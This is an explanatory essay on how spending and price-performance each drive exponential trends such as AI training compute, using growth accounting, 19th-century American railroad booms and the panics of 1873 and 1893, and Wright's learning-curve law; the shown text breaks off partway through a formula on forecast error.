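# Spending-driven and efficiency-driven exponential trends and how long they last

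## How spending and efficiency each produce exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up represents a multiplication, it forms a straight line, and a steeper line means a larger yearly factor. Forecasters like these lines because they are easy to extend. But you can't tell from the line what produces the growth, and that determines how long the trend will last.

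The economist William Nordhaus documented that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006, according to *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. That is an improvement of roughly 1.57× a year. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. Both trends look equally straight on a logarithmic chart, but the first rose because a dollar bought more computing each year, while the second rose largely because companies spent more dollars each year. An efficiency-driven trend like the first might last for decades, while a spending-driven trend like the second might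 last only a few years.

People can mistake spending-driven growth for efficiency-driven growth. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the growth of AI computing with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. AI computing was doubling more than five times as fast, and the post's author at first expected correspondingly huge advances. The post then cited the researcher Ryan Carey's observation that the computing a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the computing used in the largest projects, with firms making up the difference by spending more.

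### The identity and its logarithms

The relation underneath is simple:

quantity = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is how much of a service one dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. For computing, it means operations per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines it as the amount of computational resources available for a given investment. Better chip design and manufacturing raise it, as do less obvious changes such as cheaper cooling and number formats with fewer digits.

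The relation holds by definition. If a company spends $10 million and gets 10 units of computing, it got one unit per million dollars, whatever the reason. The relation is informative only when someone measures at least two of its three terms separately over several years.

Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. If spending grows 3× a year and price-performance 1.5×, the quantity grows 4.5×. This makes it awkward to say how much of the growth each factor supplied, because 3 and 1.5 do not add up to 4.5. Their logarithms do add:

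ln(growth of quantity) = ln(growth of spending) + ln(growth of price-performance)

Each growth is a yearly factor, such as 3 or 1.5, and ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing either term on the right by the term on the left gives the share of growth that comes from spending or from price-performance. Here, spending accounts for 1.099 of 1.504, or 73%, and price-performance for the other 27%. A trend is spending-driven when most of its growth comes from spending more each year, and efficiency-driven when most comes from better price-performance.

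Epoch AI applies this method to training compute, using more than two factors. It divides the logarithm of each factor's yearly growth by the sum of the logarithms to get that factor's share of the total growth. When Epoch fitted a trend to each factor separately, the trends multiplied to about 3.6× a year, while a direct fit to training compute gave about 4.2×. The separate trends covered different sets of models because some models' records lacked one figure and others lacked another. When Epoch restricted the calculation to models with every figure, the gap closed.

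Economists have long used a similar split, called growth accounting, for whole countries. It separates growth in inputs (workers, schooling, machines) from growth in output per unit of input, known as total factor productivity. In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, Krugman (1994) used this method to explain why Soviet growth slowed and why he expected Singapore's to slow too, concluding that "input-driven growth is inevitably limited". Singapore's economy grew 8.5% a year from 1966 to 1990, while the employed share of its population rose from 27% to 51% and investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. The employed share cannot double from 51%, and Krugman thought an investment share of 70% ridiculous.

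One limit in Krugman's argument also applies to the identity above: nobody can spend a growing fraction of a country's income indefinitely. His other limit, diminishing returns to additional machines, does not. He held that a twelfth bulldozer on a building site adds less than the first, but the identity has no such term because every dollar spent on computing in a given year buys the same amount.

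### Share of output and the ceiling

Share of output is spending on an activity divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The figure means little without the country and the year, and the spending has to cover the same length of time as the GDP. For example, Carey (2018), in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, estimated that spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, peaked at around 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the peak at 0.4%. Most of the difference arises because the passage Carey quoted in support compares the project's three-year cost with the GDP of 1945 alone.

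Analysts must also decide what to count as spending. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as track, buildings and chips. When a company buys $1 billion of chips and uses them for many training runs, analysts assign each run a share of the price, called its amortised cost. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9× a year from 2019 to 2025, whereas *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the amortised cost of training runs rose 2.4× a year. Part of the gap arises because runs have become longer, so each one uses up more of the hardware's life. The rest comes from staff costs, which the hardware figure leaves out.

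Measuring spending across a whole country can require estimates. To express the American data-centre boom as a share of US GDP, Epoch AI adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment and the amount by which spending on computers exceeds its earlier trend. The construction figure comes from the Census Bureau, but Epoch had to estimate the networking figure from market research. Much of the money behind such a boom comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle.

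The ceiling is the share of output above which, by assumption, spending on an activity will not go. With a ceiling in hand one can work out how long a spending-driven trend has left. Each year the share multiplies by the growth of spending and divides by the growth of output, so after *t* years

share = present share × (growth of spending / growth of output)^t

Setting the share equal to the ceiling and taking logarithms of both sides gives

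years left = ln(ceiling share / present share) / (ln(growth of spending) − ln(growth of output))

The numerator measures how much room spending has left to grow, and the denominator measures how much faster spending grows than the economy. Carey described the same calculation in words, based on the growth in the cost of experiments, their present cost and the most that anyone could spend. He kept his maximum fixed in dollars, which leaves out economic growth, but this matters little for a trend as fast as the one he studied.

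When spending grows no faster than output, the denominator is zero or negative and the trend never reaches the ceiling. The activity can then keep growing for as long as price-performance improves.

### An invented example

An imaginary country has an output of $10 trillion a year, growing at 5%. One of its industries spends $1 billion a year, or 0.01% of that output, on some service. The quantity of that service grows 4× a year and price-performance improves 1.4× a year, so spending must grow 4 / 1.4 = 2.86× a year.

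In logarithms, the quantity grows by 1.386 a year, of which spending supplies 1.050 and price-performance 0.336. So 76% of the growth comes from spending and 24% from efficiency. Now suppose a ceiling of 1% of output, which is a hundred times the present share. Then

years left = ln(100) / (1.050 − 0.049) = 4.605 / 1.001 = 4.6

At that point the country produces about $12.5 trillion a year and the industry spends $125 billion. Spending has doubled almost exactly seven times, so it started with about seven doublings left. Doublings left is the number of times spending can still double before it reaches the ceiling, and it is often easier to remember than the number of years. At 2.86× a year, each doubling takes about eight months.

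It is hard to tell beforehand that the limit is near. After four years, the industry still takes only 0.55% of output, a little over half of the 1% ceiling, and the quantity has grown 4× every year. The share reaches 1% about seven months later.

Growth continues more slowly after the limit. Spending can still rise with the economy, at 1.05× a year, and price-performance still improves by 1.4× a year, so the quantity grows 1.05 × 1.4 = 1.47× a year. It grew almost 590-fold in the 4.6 years before the limit, and repeating that at the new pace would take about 16.5 years. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) made a similar calculation for AI but held spending flat after the limit, leaving only price-performance to drive growth.

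| | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of spending, per year | 2.86× | 1.05× |
| Growth of price-performance, per year | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Growth of the quantity, per year | 4× | 1.47× |
| Time for the quantity to double | 6 months | about 22 months |

How long the trend lasts depends much more on how fast spending grows than on the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling to 2% adds about eight months. Even if the industry could absorb the country's entire output, the trend would end after 9.2 years. But if spending grew only 10% a year, the same hundredfold headroom would last 99 years.

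A spending-driven trend can therefore last a long time. GDP per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year since 1950. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) attributes more than 80% of that growth to changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling, a larger employed share of the population and a larger share of people doing research. He calls these level effects because each one raises income to a higher level without raising the long-run growth rate. Together they sustained growth for more than fifty years because the shares rose slowly. A trend is more likely to end soon if it depends on a share that multiplies every year.

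### What the identity leaves out

The identity treats spending and price-performance as separate, but in practice each can affect the other. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage, the learning rate, with each doubling of cumulative production. Where the law holds, more spending increases production and so improves price-performance. Better price-performance can in turn attract more spending. While the cost of computation was falling in Nordhaus's data, the share of US GDP spent on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, according to Epoch AI, although the rise did not continue.

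When demand for chips outpaces supply, prices rise and a dollar buys less computing. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that excess demand was driving prices of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, to two or three times retail. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that if spending stopped rising, chip designers' profit margins should shrink, and a dollar would then buy more computing than the earlier trend implies. The commenter preferred to split the growth of training compute into computing per unit of chip area, worldwide chip production, the share of chips that one run uses and the length of the run. This breakdown is also true by definition, but it emphasizes factory capacity as the limit, while the breakdown into spending and efficiency emphasizes budgets.

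The percentages from the logarithms describe what happened, but they don't show what would have happened otherwise. In the invented example, had spending stayed flat, the quantity might have grown more slowly than 1.4× a year, because the spending may have been paying for the improvement.

Research costs may also be missing from the spending figure. The density of transistors on chips grew at a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, but Jones reports that doubling it took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period as at the start. This looks like a pure efficiency trend if we count only what customers pay for chips, but including research reveals rising spending, which has its own ceiling. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that if total spending on chips levelled off, chip companies' research budgets would too, and gains in price-performance might fall to nearly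 nothing. Nesov replied that the historical trend had survived many changes in what was driving it, and that he used it as an anchor without being confident in it. If the commenter is right, the 1.47× in the example is too high.

Measurement can also change how much growth is attributed to spending and how much to efficiency. Yasuba (2001) argued in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle* that the figures, properly interpreted, did not show slow productivity growth in East Asia. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth left after subtracting the contribution of inputs, so any error in measuring the inputs ends up in it. Price-performance has the same weakness when someone calculates it by dividing a quantity by spending, without a separate record of prices.

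Finally, the ceiling is an assumption. Forecasters usually base it on large national projects of the past, but their estimates of spending on those projects differ. For American spending at the time of the Apollo Moon programme, Carey gives about 0.5% of GDP a year, Epoch AI about 0.8% at the peak and Lohn and Musser 2.2%. With these ceilings, the trend in the invented example would last 3.9, 4.4 and 5.4 years, so a more than fourfold disagreement about the ceiling moves its end by a year and a half. That uncertainty is tolerable for a trend this fast, but it would amount to decades if the share rose by only a few per cent a year.

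Output may also depart from its old path, particularly if the activity itself makes the economy more productive. In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Wachter infers from the scale of AI investment that investors expect productivity to rise by a factor of about 2.7 in the near term. If output rose by the same factor, so would the ceiling in dollars, which would add about one year in the example. Carey estimated that the AI trend of 2018 could last much beyond a decade only if output began to grow tenfold or more a year.

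Spending can also stop growing well before it reaches a ceiling. A government may accept a loss on a project, but a company normally stops when the next dollar would no longer be profitable. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models that decision for large language models. Under most of its assumptions about customers, training compute is already growing faster than a profit-maximising firm would choose. Present growth fits the model only where customers' willingness to pay tapers off slightly as quality improves. For a given ceiling, the lifetime formula therefore gives the latest date a spending-driven trend can end.

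## American railroad building and the panics of 1873 and 1893

Work on the first major American railroad, the Baltimore and Ohio, began in 1828. The country had about 30,000 miles of line by 1860 and 238,000 by 1909. The money for them came in waves, each of which rose steeply for some years and then collapsed. Railroads therefore give several examples of a spending-driven trend ending, along with good records of what kept growing after the spending fell.

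### Miles and money before the Civil War

Mileage is the easiest measure of railroad building to count. *Railroad Investment Before the Civil War* (Wicker, 1960) compares the figures of Henry Varnum Poor, who published a railroad manual, with those that Armin Shuman compiled for the 1880 census. Poor's total rises from 23 miles in 1830 to 2,818 in 1840, 9,021 in 1850 and 30,626 in 1860. It doubled nearly seven times in the 1830s, starting from almost nothing, and about 1.7 times in each of the next two decades.

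New mileage doesn't reliably show how much was spent in any one year, though. Poor gives 1,360 new miles for 1854 and Shuman gives 3,442, even though their running totals stay close. Companies also spent most of the money before a line opened, as Wicker pointed out, so counting miles opened dates the spending too late. By late 1829 the Baltimore and Ohio had spent more than $735,000 preparing 25 miles of roadbed but had completed only 3 miles of track.

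*Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States* (Pereira, Pereira and Hausman, 2017) compares yearly estimates of railroad investment with GDP. The investment figures are net of wear on existing track and equipment. From 1828 to 1860, investment grew 17.2% a year and GDP 4.6%, so investment's share of GDP doubled about every six years. The share averaged 0.60% in the 1830s, 0.68% in the 1840s and 1.72% in the 1850s, with a peak of 2.6% in 1854. If it had kept doubling at that pace from the peak, it would have passed 20% by 1872.

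The growth came in two booms. During the 1830s the share rose from 0.2% to more than 0.9%. State governments borrowed heavily to help pay for railroads, expecting rising land values and tax revenue to cover the debt. After the financial panics of 1837 and 1839, many states defaulted on their bonds, and railroad investment fell until 1843. Between 1842 and 1852, eleven states adopted new constitutions with rules on public debt that restricted this source of money. The boom of the early 1850s relied instead on private investors and federal land, and it peaked three years before the panic of 1857.

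Pereira and colleagues also estimated that when GDP grew one percentage point faster, railroad investment grew about seven points faster the following year. Railroad investment affected GDP too, but far less. An industry this sensitive to the economy can multiply its spending in a few good years and cut it just as quickly.

### Doublings in each boom

The main source for the years after 1870 is Ulmer's (1960) *Appendices and Index to "Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities"*, which gives gross investment (before subtracting wear) for every year to 1950. Investment reached $420 million in 1871, fell to about $105 million by 1875, climbed to $440 million in 1881, fell to $150 million in 1885 and climbed again to $433 million in 1893.

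The three peaks in railroad building were almost the same size. After each collapse, most of the next boom only brought building back to its previous peak. Adjusted for construction prices, the 1881 peak was 19% higher than the 1871 peak, and the 1893 peak was only 8% higher than the 1881 peak.

In *The Nature and Limitations of the Data*, Ulmer (1954) warned against relying on estimates for single years before 1910. He had samples from company reports for about every third year and filled the gaps using miles of track. When he tried this method on 1912 to 1928, for which he had reported figures, his estimates missed by 12% on average and moved in the wrong direction in seven of sixteen years. Averaging over five years removed much of the error, so the table below uses five-year averages for the later booms.

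| Boom | What rose | From | To | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 to 1839 | Net investment, share of GDP | 0.2% | 0.9% | about 2 |
| 1840s to 1854 | Net investment, share of GDP | 0.68% (average of the 1840s) | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| 1860s to early 1870s | Miles added per year | 1,500 | over 4,000 | at least 1.4 |
| 1876 to 1882 | Gross investment, 1929 dollars | $254 million | $711 million | 1.5 |
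| 1886 to 1891 | Gross investment, 1929 dollars | $498 million | $738 million | 0.6 |
| 1897 to 1911 | Gross investment, 1929 dollars | $207 million | $1,123 million | 2.4 |

The rows measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly. Averaging also lowers the peaks. In Ulmer's yearly figures, spending almost quadrupled between 1878 and 1881, nearly two doublings in three years. Even so, none of these booms had more than about two and a half doublings on these measures. The longest lasted fourteen years, from 1897 to 1911.

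### How large a share of output?

In the March draft of *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, put railroad investment at an average of 2.4% of GDP from 1865 to 1890. The broadcaster CNA reported 2.2% for the late 1800s from his September version. The choice of years could easily account for the difference, because railroad spending varied widely. In Ulmer's series, it averaged $393 million a year from 1870 to 1872 and $119 million from 1874 to 1879.

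Ulmer's own figures give a similar result. They total $5.1 billion for 1870 to 1890, or $243 million a year. US output rose from roughly $8 billion to $15 billion over that period and averaged about $11 billion, so the railroads' share was 2.2%.

Ulmer's 2.2% is gross, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.72% that Pereira and colleagues found for the 1850s, which is net of wear. Wear was small at first and grew with the network. Ulmer estimates that it equalled 15% of gross investment in 1870 and 50% in 1890. Subtracting wear for the whole period lowers the 2.2% to about 1.4%.

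Ulmer's gross figures are probably too low. Fishlow (1966) argued in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* that Ulmer had misread the companies' accounts. Railroads charged the replacement of worn-out equipment to running costs, so the capital accounts that Ulmer sampled left it out. Fishlow calculated that the true total for 1870 to 1910 could be as much as $1.6 billion, or about 15%, higher. The correction would be smaller the more the companies had exaggerated the cost of their lines in their accounts. Adding the full 15% to the gross figure raises the net share for 1870 to 1890 to about 1.8%. Measured the same way, the railroads' share of the country's output in the 1850s was about the same or somewhat higher. Estimates of 2.5% or more for the period before the Civil War fit only the peak year of 1854.

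In Ulmer's series, the share of US GDP absorbed by railroads was highest in 1871, when $420 million came to a little over 5% of output. Fishlow's correction would raise this to about 6% at most. The share was therefore below the 10% to 20% that people sometimes claim in every year after 1870. Reaching 10% in 1871 would have required around $800 million, nearly twice what Ulmer found, and reaching 20% would have required $1.6 billion, about four times everything that passengers and shippers paid the railroads that year.

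The claim may confuse output with investment. If a country invests a fifth of its output, then spending 2% to 4% of output on railroads amounts to 10% to 20% of its investment. That would fit a remark by Ulmer (1954) in *Long Cycles* that railroads were a large share of total investment in the early years.

### The panic of 1873

Railroads could not pay for their expansion out of earnings. Fishlow estimated their total receipts in 1870 at $388 million, and Ulmer put their capital spending that year at $380 million. Funding that spending from receipts would have left almost nothing for fuel, wages or interest. The companies borrowed instead, mainly by selling bonds, which promise investors a fixed rate of interest and repayment on a set date.

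Financing railroad construction with bonds is risky because the interest is due whether or not the trains are running. A half-finished line earns very little, so the company has to keep selling new bonds to finish the line and to pay interest on the old ones.

Land grants were meant to reduce this difficulty. The federal government gave railroads public land, at first through the states and later directly, and companies could sell the land or borrow against it. But land far from any settlement was worth little until trains reached it, so its value as security depended on the company finishing the line, and lenders were worried that it would not.

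The Northern Pacific, which Congress chartered in 1864 to connect Lake Superior with the Pacific coast, had one of the largest land grants. In 1870 Jay Cooke & Company, a Philadelphia bank that had sold the Union's bonds to the public during the Civil War, agreed to sell the railroad's bonds. Too few investors bought them, so the bank lent the railroad its own money to keep construction going. On 18 September 1873 the bank ran out of cash and closed. Depositors rushed to withdraw money from other banks, and two days later the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

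After that, companies that depended on new bonds could not sell them, and many stopped paying interest on the old ones. These defaults made investors even less willing to lend. Railroad investment fell to $148 million in 1874 and $105 million in 1875, a quarter of its 1871 level. It stayed near that level until 1879 and did not pass its old peak until 1881.

Cooke's failure may have made the fall worse without starting it. In Ulmer's series, spending had already dropped 10% between 1871 and 1872. Because he estimated missing years from track mileage, which lags behind spending, the real downturn may have begun even earlier. The historian L. H. Jenks, whom Wicker quotes, held that railroad construction between 1850 and the 1890s usually turned before the rest of the economy. The yearly figures are too rough to settle this, but they fit the view that lenders were already pulling back when Cooke's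 bank failed.

Traffic had not kept up with investment either. The book value of American railroads (their cost as recorded in company accounts) was $2.2 billion at the start of 1870, according to Fishlow's preferred source, and $5 billion at the start of 1880, by Ulmer's estimate. Fishlow's figures imply that annual receipts from freight and passengers rose from $370 million to $560 million over the decade. Receipts per dollar of book value therefore fell from about 17 cents a year to 11 cents.

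Book values are unreliable because companies often recorded more than they had spent. Poor's manual claimed that some 40% of the railroad shares outstanding in 1900 represented no real investment. Still, receipts per dollar invested fell unless inflated accounting caused a large part of the increase in book value.

The way railroads were built explains much of the shortfall. Fishlow found that before the Civil War, companies mostly extended their lines into settled areas. Ulmer (1954), in *Long-Term Trends*, described later builders who completed lines through nearly empty country and then tried to attract towns and industries to them. A railroad needs its grading, track, bridges and stations before it can carry any freight, so its early capacity may be many times what its customers need. The later builders were counting on traffic that would take decades to arrive, but their interest payments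 started immediately.

### The panic of 1893

By the 1890s the industry as a whole depended less on borrowing to pay for new construction. Receipts from freight and passengers reached about $1 billion in 1890, while Ulmer put that year's capital spending at $231 million. Receipts per dollar of book value had recovered slightly, to 12 cents. But the companies still owed interest on the debts from earlier booms.

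The Philadelphia and Reading, a large coal-carrying railroad, failed in February 1893. That spring and summer, investors came to fear that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. Foreign holders sold American securities, depositors withdrew money from banks, and credit became scarce. Railroads that had planned to replace old loans with new ones could no longer do so. The Erie, the Northern Pacific, the Union Pacific and the Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe failed before the end of the year.

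These companies went into receivership, in which a court appointed a manager, called a receiver, to run the railroad while its owners and creditors negotiated over the debts. Receivers generally kept the trains running and postponed interest payments, and creditors usually accepted lower fixed charges. The losses fell mostly on the people who had financed the lines, and the lines stayed in use.

Investment fell further than it had in the 1870s. Ulmer's yearly figures drop 89%, from $433 million in 1893 to $190 million in 1894, $69 million in 1895 and $48 million in both 1896 and 1897. From 1895 to 1898 the companies spent too little to offset the wear on their existing track and equipment. Spending did not pass its 1893 level until 1906.

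It is uncertain how high railroad spending was before the panic of 1893. Ulmer estimated that it rose from $237 million in 1891 to $407 million in 1892, but Fishlow cited these years as a striking error in the series, because companies opened less than half as much track in 1892 as in 1891. Mileage suggests that the main expansion had already ended. The network grew by about 75,000 miles between 1879 and 1889 and by only 29,000 over the next ten years. If Fishlow is right, construction was already slowing when the panic began, much as it had been before Cooke's failure in 1873.

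Britain had gone through a similar boom in the 1840s, with different financing. In the railway mania, investors bought shares for a small deposit and promised to pay the rest in instalments when the company asked. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847 because the companies were still collecting the instalments. The delay fits R. C. O. Matthews's assumption, reported by Wicker, that a British line in the 1830s took about two years to build. When credit tightened in 1847, many shareholders struggled to pay, and spending dropped. British companies at this stage had relied much less on bonds than American ones, which suggests that a collapse did not require fixed interest payments. Investors had committed to more construction than they could comfortably pay for, and traffic on the new lines proved less profitable than they had hoped.

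### What outlived the spending

Freight traffic kept growing through both slumps. The standard unit is the ton-mile, one ton of goods carried one mile. The table below uses Fishlow's estimates of freight and rates. Capital is his measure of track and equipment, after subtracting wear, at the end of the previous year. The last column divides his index of total output, which includes passengers, by that capital.

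| Year | Freight (billion ton-miles) | Rate (cents per ton-mile) | Capital (1909 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1910 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1859 | 2.6 | 2.58 | 10 | 17 |
| 1870 | 11.7 | 2.18 | 17 | 36 |
| 1880 | 32.3 | 1.29 | 32 | 44 |
| 1890 | 80.0 | 0.92 | 62 | 53 |
| 1900 | 144.0 | 0.73 | 72 | 76 |
| 1910 | 255.0 | 0.75 | 100 | 100 |

During the 1890s, when spending on construction collapsed, capital grew only 17%, but freight rose 80% and the average rate fell by a fifth. The 1870s included six years of slump, and rates fell 41%, more than in any other decade after the Civil War.

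We can split the growth of freight, like that of computing, into growth in spending and growth in how much a dollar buys. Between 1870 and 1900, freight grew by a factor of 12.3. Customers spent 4.1 times as much on it, and each dollar paid for 3 times as much freight. In logarithms, spending accounts for 56% of the growth and cheaper freight for 44%. The true share of cheaper freight was lower, because prices in general also fell over these years and Fishlow's rates are not adjusted for that.

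Larger freight cars, heavier locomotives and cheaper steel rails made freight cheaper. Fishlow estimated that manufacturers doubled the capacity of freight cars between the 1870s and 1880s with little extra weight, and nearly doubled it again by the early twentieth century. Heavier locomotives could pull longer trains, and their price rose more slowly than their weight. In 1876 a 20-ton engine cost $7,000 and a 40-ton engine $9,200. Steel rails fell from $67.52 a ton in 1880 to $29.25 in 1889, so the same money bought more than twice as much rail.

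Traffic also grew by using capacity built during earlier booms. According to Ulmer, the railroads had $15 of track and equipment for every dollar of annual output in 1880 and $6.50 in 1900, measured in 1929 prices. Once a line existed, a company could carry much more on it by adding cars, or a second track in places, without grading a new route.

Some of the improvement of the 1890s came from better equipment, but some was a delayed return on money that investors had spent in the 1870s and 1880s, often at a loss. This delay makes it harder to separate spending from efficiency. Someone using a record that begins after spending fell would attribute all the improvement to efficiency.

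### How much did railroads add to output?

Economists still disagree about how much the country gained from the railroads. In 1964 Robert Fogel estimated what he called the social saving, the difference between the cost of moving goods by rail and the cost of moving the same goods by water and wagon. He concluded that for farm products in 1890 it came to only a few per cent of national output. Canals and rivers were slow, but they would have served much of the country at a tolerable price.

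Critics object that this method measures only the direct saving on transport. It leaves out factories that grew because they could reach more customers, and demand for iron and labour during construction. Pereira and colleagues, who tried to include such effects for the years before 1860, estimated that each dollar of railroad investment eventually added $4.20 to GDP, a return of 15.5% a year if spread over ten years. They inferred the effect from how two series moved over about thirty years, which is a short record to support such a large estimate.

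The economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg give a much higher estimate. According to the headline of a summary of their working paper by the Washington think tank ITIF (2020), US GDP in 1890 would have been 25% lower without railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that doubling a county's access to railroads raised its manufacturing productivity by 43.2% between 1860 and 1880.

The main difference from Fogel is an assumption about markets. If every business already employs the right number of workers and machines, cheaper transport is worth roughly what it saves in transport costs. If businesses in many counties are too small, because capital is hard to obtain or prices are too far above cost, railroads bring a further gain by helping those businesses expand. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that these distortions were large, and most of the gap between the estimates of a few per cent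 and 25% depends on whether they measured them correctly.

Even the largest estimate of the railroads' contribution to output makes little difference to how long the trend could last. If the economy would have been 25% smaller without railroads, it was a third larger with them. If railroad spending can't exceed a fixed share of output, that extra output allows less than half of one additional doubling.

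### What ended each boom

The railroad booms ended at different shares of GDP, which suggests that a fixed ceiling on the share did not stop them. In net terms, the boom of the 1830s ended at about 0.9% of GDP and that of the 1850s at 2.6%. In gross terms, spending peaked at roughly 5% of output in 1871, a little under 4% in 1881 and 3% in 1893. Each peak after 1871 was lower than the one before, even though the country had already devoted a larger share of its output to railroads.

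Credit explains the timing of the slumps in railroad building better than the need for transport does. State borrowing failed after 1837, and private bond finance failed in 1873 and again in 1893. Each time, the companies needed new money from outside, and lenders stopped providing it much faster than the country's need for transport changed.

Lack of paying traffic is harder to separate from credit, since lenders withdraw when they doubt that a line will earn enough to pay its interest. It appears to have mattered more in 1873, when receipts had fallen far behind investment, than in 1893, when they had begun to catch up. Customers still wanted railroads in both cases. Freight volumes more than doubled in the 1870s and rose 80% in the 1890s, but the traffic came too late and at rates too low for the lenders.

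Railroad spending could therefore recover after each collapse as long as traffic kept growing. After 1918, traffic levelled off through the 1920s and then fell sharply in the Depression, and cars and trucks took much of the short-distance business. According to Ulmer, net investment averaged $256 million a year in 1929 dollars between 1897 and 1920, then fell to $141 million between 1920 and 1934 and $67 million between 1934 and 1948.

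## Learning curves and the link between production and cost

Railroad freight kept getting cheaper after spending on construction collapsed, partly because traffic was filling lines that earlier investors had paid for. In manufacturing, spending can also lower prices through learning, as Wright's law describes. Where this effect is strong, an improvement that looks efficiency-driven may depend on spending that grows every year.

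### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a paper on the factors that affect the cost of aeroplanes. He proposed that when a plant builds one model, the cost of each aircraft falls as a power of the number the plant has built so far. In symbols,

c = a · x^(−b)

where *c* is the cost of one unit, *x* is cumulative production (all the units made so far), *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is a positive constant. When *x* doubles, the cost multiplies by 2^(−b), however large *x* already was, which gives

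learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Wright's aircraft had a learning rate of about 20%, for which *b* is 0.32. If the 100th aircraft takes 1,000 hours of labour, the 200th takes 800, the 400th 640 and the 800th 512. Each further 20% reduction takes twice as many aircraft as the one before.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers fitted the same curve to whole industries over several decades, during which companies redesigned their products, built larger factories and paid for research. In those fits, cumulative production is a proxy for all of these changes. The curve shows that cost and production moved together, but it can't establish by itself that learning was the cause, despite the name "learning curve".

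### Why a learning curve can look like steady progress

In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, combined Wright's law with exponential growth in production. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*, starting from x₀:

x = x₀ · e^(gt)

Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = a · x₀^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

Cost therefore falls at a constant rate of *b* times *g* a year, and nobody could tell from prices alone whether time or growing production caused the fall. Researchers call such a steady fall over time a generalised Moore's law, after the trend in transistors.

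If a product has a 20% learning rate and its cumulative production grows 40% a year, its unit cost is multiplied by 1.4^(−0.32), or about 0.90, each year, so it falls about 10%. Annual output also grows 40% a year, so spending on the product rises about 26% a year (1.4 × 0.90 ≈ 1.26).

The logarithm of output grows by 0.336 a year, of which falling unit costs contribute 0.108 and rising spending contributes 0.228. Efficiency's share is 32%, which equals *b*. Under Sahal's assumptions the share always equals *b*, because when output grows at rate *g*, unit cost falls at *b* times *g* and spending grows at (1 − *b*) times *g*. Efficiency therefore supplies more than half of the growth only if the learning rate is above 29%, and spending can stay flat only if the learning rate is 50%. A product with Wright's 20% learning rate has a spending-driven trend, even though its price falls every year.

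Now suppose output stops growing after rising 40% a year. The last year's output is about 29% of everything made so far, so if factories repeat it each year, cumulative production rises 29% in the first year, 22% in the second and 8% in the tenth. The table shows how much the cost falls in each case. In the middle column, buyers spend the same amount each year and get more units as the price drops.

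| | Output grows 40% a year | Spending stays constant | Output stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost decline in year 1 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Cost decline in year 5 | 10.3% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Cost decline in year 10 | 10.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Total decline over ten years | 66% | 41% | 35% |

While output grows 40% a year, the cost halves every 6.4 years. If output is constant, the cost takes almost 27 years to halve. If the cost fell with time regardless of production, the decline would stay at 10.3% a year in all three columns. The two explanations lead to the same forecast until the growth rate of production changes.

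### How well the trends have held

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these explanations on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. Using hindcasting, they fitted a formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what happened.

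"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared Wright's law, the generalised Moore's law, Goddard's formula, in which cost depends on annual rather than cumulative production, and combinations of these. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information that annual production does not. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between formulas.

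Sahal's explanation accounts for the small gap between Wright and Moore. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology. The value of *b* they calculated from the growth rates of cost and production closely matched the value they got by fitting Wright's law directly. Annual production rarely fell by much in their data, so few cases could show whether costs keep falling when production doesn't grow.

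A forecast that extends a trend becomes less reliable the further ahead it reaches, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, so that each year's surprise permanently shifts the line from which the next year starts. If a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the average squared error grows in proportion to

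τ + τ²/m

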